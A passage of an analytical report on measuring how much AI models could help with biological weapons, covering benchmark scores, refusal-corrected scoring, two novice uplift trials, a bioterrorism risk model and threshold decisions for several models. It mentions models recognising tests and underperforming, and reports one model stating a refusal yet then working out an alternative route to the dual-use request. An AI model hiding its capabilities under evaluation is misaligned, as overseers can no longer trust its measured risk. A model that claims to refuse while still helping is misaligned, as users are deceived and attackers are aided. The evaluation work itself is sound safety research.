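The third premise is the hardest to check. A model may refuse to answer, lack tools that an attacker would give it, or recognise that it is being tested and hold back. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that this awareness may be more common than the company believes, and that models may have stronger covert capabilities. Those warnings come from a chapter on misaligned models rather than biology, but a model that hid its knowledge of biology would also make a rule-out unreliable. In the example above, if a dangerous model passed only two times in three because it sometimes underperformed, a fail would leave a 14% chance that the model was dangerous,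 instead of 2%.

### Scores in 2026

The fourth premise is now usually false for the leading models. The table shows SecureBio's April 2026 results for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, next to the expert scores that Reflection AI lists for the same tests.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Experts | Questions GPT-5.5 refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | 52.0% | 22.1% | None |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 56.2% | 33% | None |
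| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) | 64.7% | 31% | 0.1% |
| World Class Bio | 53.2% | 14% | 4.9% |

GPT-5.5 outscored every expert on all four tests, except one who answered only two World Class Bio questions. It was the second model to beat every virologist on VCT, after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best VCT score was about 44% in spring 2025, and Anthropic reported 58% for Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. Different organisations ran these tests, so the trend is approximate.

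Later model reports describe smaller differences between models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, found that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across its chemical and biological evaluations. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November. The most informative published results for that model come from exercises with expert teams rather than from question sets.

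### What remains measurable

Models already outscore human experts on VCT, so the comparison with people is no longer a useful measure of progress. Scores on VCT can still rise, though, so the test can still be used to distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. Epoch AI judged in 2025 that WMDP and LAB-Bench were largely saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to show such differences.

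Saturated question sets are still useful for testing weaker models. If a developer filters hazardous text out of a model's training data, or releases a small model, a low score on an old, easy test is good evidence that the model lacks the hazardous knowledge.

For the strongest models, evaluators can look at which questions a model still gets wrong. Ten mistakes about one essential technique could mark a real obstacle, while ten scattered mistakes probably don't. Evaluators can also ask models to predict experimental results, as Donoughe suggests. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published on 30 October for a life-science model, lists eight biological and chemical tests. Four are familiar tests of protocols, troubleshooting, virology and knowledge of biological risks. The others include predicting a protein's function and predicting whether the outer shell of a gene-therapy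 virus will package its contents.

Predictions of this kind are more relevant to skilled designers than to novices. To learn whether a model would help a novice, an evaluator eventually has to watch novices use it.

### Ninety refusals in a hundred

The third premise fails most visibly when a model refuses to answer. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 questions and answers 8 of the other 10 correctly. It scores 8% if refusals count as wrong and 80% if the evaluator leaves them out, a method SecureBio calls refusal-corrected scoring.

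The 8% score counts every refusal as a question the model couldn't answer. The model might know the answers to all 90 refused questions or to none of them, so its score if it had answered every question could be anywhere from 8% to 98%.

The 80% score applies to the whole set only if the ten answered questions are typical of it, which is unlikely. Models refuse questions that look dangerous, so the ten may cover routine techniques that any good model can explain, which would make 80% too high. It could also be too low, because detecting the danger may require a good grasp of the subject, and the model would then answer the questions on which it is weakest. Even if the ten were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 49% to 94%.

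The 8% score measures how much help an ordinary user would get without trying to bypass the safeguards. To measure the model's knowledge, the evaluator needs a helpful-only version of it.

Real cases come close to this one. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of HPCT but outscored GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered, and SecureBio put a warning sign beside the result on its chart. Lower refusal rates can also make a ranking unreliable. On World Class Bio, GPT-5.2 scored 56.2% after correction and refused about 16% of questions, so its score on the full set could be between 47% and 63%. If GPT-5.5's 53.2% is also a corrected score, its range is 51% to 55%. GPT-5.2's reported score is three points higher, but either model could come out ahead if both answered every question.

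Correcting a score for refusals also assumes that a model gives no help once it says it is refusing. SecureBio found a counterexample in ABLE, its set of protein design tasks. In one task, GPT-5.5 made a refusal statement in every run, but in many of those runs it then researched an "alternative" workflow that met many of the criteria for the original, dual-use request. The corrected score excludes any run with a refusal statement, so it would omit help that an attacker would receive.

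The safeguards around a model can distort a score without any visible refusal. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the system switched to a less capable model after some biology queries, and that an August update cut these switches by about 85%. Someone testing the public version of Fable 5 before the update could have graded the weaker model's answers. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) followed models from ten developers between 6 October and 5 November. Most barely changed, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%.

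### Two trials with novices

A question set measures how well a model does alone, but the threat is a person using a model. Two studies from 2026 compared novices who had AI models and the internet with novices who had only the internet, and their results were very different.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a real laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a study done entirely on computers.

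| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Five laboratory tasks, three of which form the core sequence | Eight sets of biosecurity-relevant problems |
| Time | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
| Main result | 5.2% completed the core sequence with AI, 6.6% without | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| 95% confidence interval for the ratio | 0.24 to 2.62 | 2.63 to 6.87 |

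The laboratory trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. The 77 people in the AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. The other 76 were in the internet group. Both groups had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of objectives, but no protocols and no help from staff. The core sequence was to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a virus of a type used in gene therapy. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed all three tasks.

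With so few completions, the trial cannot show that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The other results mostly favour AI. In cell culture, 69% of the AI group succeeded, against 55% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers decided to pool all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is the most plausible reading, and a fourfold one looks very unlikely for these models and tasks.

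Part of the gap between the two studies exists because a success rate can't exceed 100%. More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, so AI could not have raised that rate more than 1.8 times. But this limit doesn't explain the result for the core sequence, which only 6.6% of the internet group completed, leaving room for a fifteenfold improvement. There the difference in how the studies define success probably matters more. Each additional correct answer raises a participant's accuracy, but a participant who masters only two of the three core tasks still hasn't completed the sequence.

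It also matters whether the work is done on a computer or in a laboratory. On a computer, a model can do most of a task and the novice can submit its answer. Zhang found that models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices sometimes made the result worse. In the laboratory, a person has to do the work. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what careful technique looks like.

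Hong and colleagues also suggest that novices could not get the models' best help. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language and include the details that matter. A novice has to notice that the cells look unhealthy before asking about them, and then recognise a wrong answer. In the DNA task, the models often suggested incorrect sequences and reagents. The AI group submitted its first order for materials sooner, but was no more likely to order the right ones. Lack of use doesn't seem to fully explain the results, because participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture.

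For these reasons, a high VCT score can be accurate and still provide little information about novices. The test measures the advice a model gives to someone who describes the problem well. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against directly comparing uplift figures across such different kinds of study, and recommends separately measuring planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure.

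### The sceptics' case

The laboratory trial is also relevant to an older dispute about whether written tests miss the main obstacles to making a biological weapon. Some biosecurity experts think they do. Epoch AI set out their objections in 2025, along with possible replies.

One objection is that a multiple-choice test can't measure whether a model's advice replaces somatic tacit knowledge, the manual skill a person learns by doing. Epoch AI replies that virologists do not seem to rank manual skill far above the other obstacles, and that much tacit knowledge isn't manual. For example, knowing what usually goes wrong with a procedure is tacit knowledge that a model can put into words.

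The trial offers evidence for both sides. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet most of the internet group managed it without one. That weakens the claim that manual skill keeps novices out. But very few people finished the whole sequence, even with good equipment and the best models of the time. The failures were partly intellectual, since many participants in 2025 failed to choose the right DNA fragments, which requires analysis. Models have since improved at that kind of analysis, so AI could help more with this step even without any progress on manual skill.

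*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a later analysis arguing that studies like this trial understate the risk because people exaggerate tacit-knowledge barriers. The analysis also reports that current models can guide a user accurately through a sensitive virology procedure, though this doesn't show that a novice could carry it out. The review also describes a robotic system that grew cells about as well as people do by hand, which could make manual skill less important for anyone with access to such equipment.

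Another objection is that an attacker would need a suitable laboratory, which virologists point out is expensive and hard to assemble without attracting attention. Epoch AI replies that many people already have access to one and some attacks may not need one. The trial can't settle this, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials.

The third objection is that a weapon needs repeated testing in the physical world, however much a model helps with the design. Hong and colleagues gave novices unlimited attempts and returned DNA sequencing results within a day, which is faster and more reliable feedback than most attackers would have. But a determined attacker could keep trying for years, rather than the eight weeks the novices had.

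The objections about skill and equipment are much weaker when the user is a trained scientist. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models could support weapons development. This suggests that evaluators should consider trained scientists as well as novices, though it doesn't show that the models gave the scientists significant help. Neither of the two trials included experts.

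### Turning results into risk estimates

Even a precise measure of uplift would not show how likely an attack is. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tried to connect the two for one threat, an individual or very small group that engineers a virus and causes an epidemic. Righetti also co-authored the laboratory trial.

The model multiplies six estimates: the number of people of a given type, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share who would get past the authorities, the share who would try in a given year, the probability that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the number of people who would then die. A capability test is mainly relevant to the second estimate. In the main scenario, AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza from about 1% to 11%, and it also helps attackers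 produce satisfactory plans.

| | Chance of such an epidemic per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti, without this AI help | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 2,000 |
| Righetti, with it | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) | 14,000 |
| Median of 11 reviewers, without it | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 2,000 |
| Median of 11 reviewers, with it | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) | 8,000 |

The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals, and the "with" rows assume no extra safeguards. The reviewers were six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records. Their agreement with Righetti is weaker evidence than it looks, because they reviewed Righetti's report and filled in the same model. The ranges are more informative. The top of Righetti's range with AI is more than 80 times the bottom, and the ranges for the two scenarios overlap.

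Some of the increase comes from more people trying rather than from greater capability. Righetti also assumes that AI would double the share of these graduates who try in a given year, from 0.03 to 0.06 per million, and no question set or laboratory trial measures that change.

The model takes a trial result as its input, not a benchmark score, and there is no established way to convert 52% on VCT into a number of extra people who could make a virus. The laboratory trial is closer to the input the model needs. Its core result was 1.4 percentage points lower with AI than without, with a rough 95% interval, calculated from the published counts, from 10 points lower to 7 points higher. The trial was too small to detect a doubling of the odds, but it is reasonable evidence against the 10-point increase in Righetti's scenario, at least for novices using mid-2025 models for eight weeks.

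A smaller increase could still matter. Righetti counts about 20 million science and engineering graduates, so one percentage point is 200,000 people. A trial with 153 participants could not detect a one-point effect. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst case, since models and people's skill in using them will both improve.

### Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.2

Anthropic decides whether each model has crossed a threshold (CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons, CB-2 for novel ones) and does not publish a risk estimate of this kind for each one. In June 2026 it judged that Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic updated the CB-2 threshold in August, so its later decisions may not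 be strictly comparable with the one in June. In September it decided that Opus 5.5 had not reached CB-2 either, because the model still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold.

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main evidence from the system card. Teams used the model on two demanding research scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth elements, and graders assessed their reports. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within the 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its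 ideas were.

The time saved nearly doubled between the two models, but the plans remained poor. For CB-2, feasibility seems a better guide than time saved, because a team that quickly produces an unworkable plan still needs the specialist whom the model was supposed to replace. The participants' claims about what they could have done are weaker evidence, because they were never tested.

Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews most major system cards, agrees that Mythos 5.2 has not crossed the threshold. But he asks what higher number would have crossed it, and the quoted results don't include that cutoff. He also expects a model to bring a step change one day, and is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance."

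His doubt is reasonable, because steady progress on separate steps can produce a sudden change in how often a model completes the whole project. If a project has ten independent steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the project 11% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes the project 60% of the time, but an evaluator watching single-step scores would see only a modest gain. Expert exercises that cover a whole project detect such a change better than question sets do, but they are slow and involve few people. In an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, MCNAIR raised Anthropic's dependence on such human-intensive evaluations and knew of no new automated test for CB-2 since May.

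A jump could also come after release. Mowshowitz expects that someone will find a way around the models' usual failures. One way might be to add a tool that checks whether an idea is really new. The model would be the same one Anthropic had tested, and its scores at release would not have predicted the jump.
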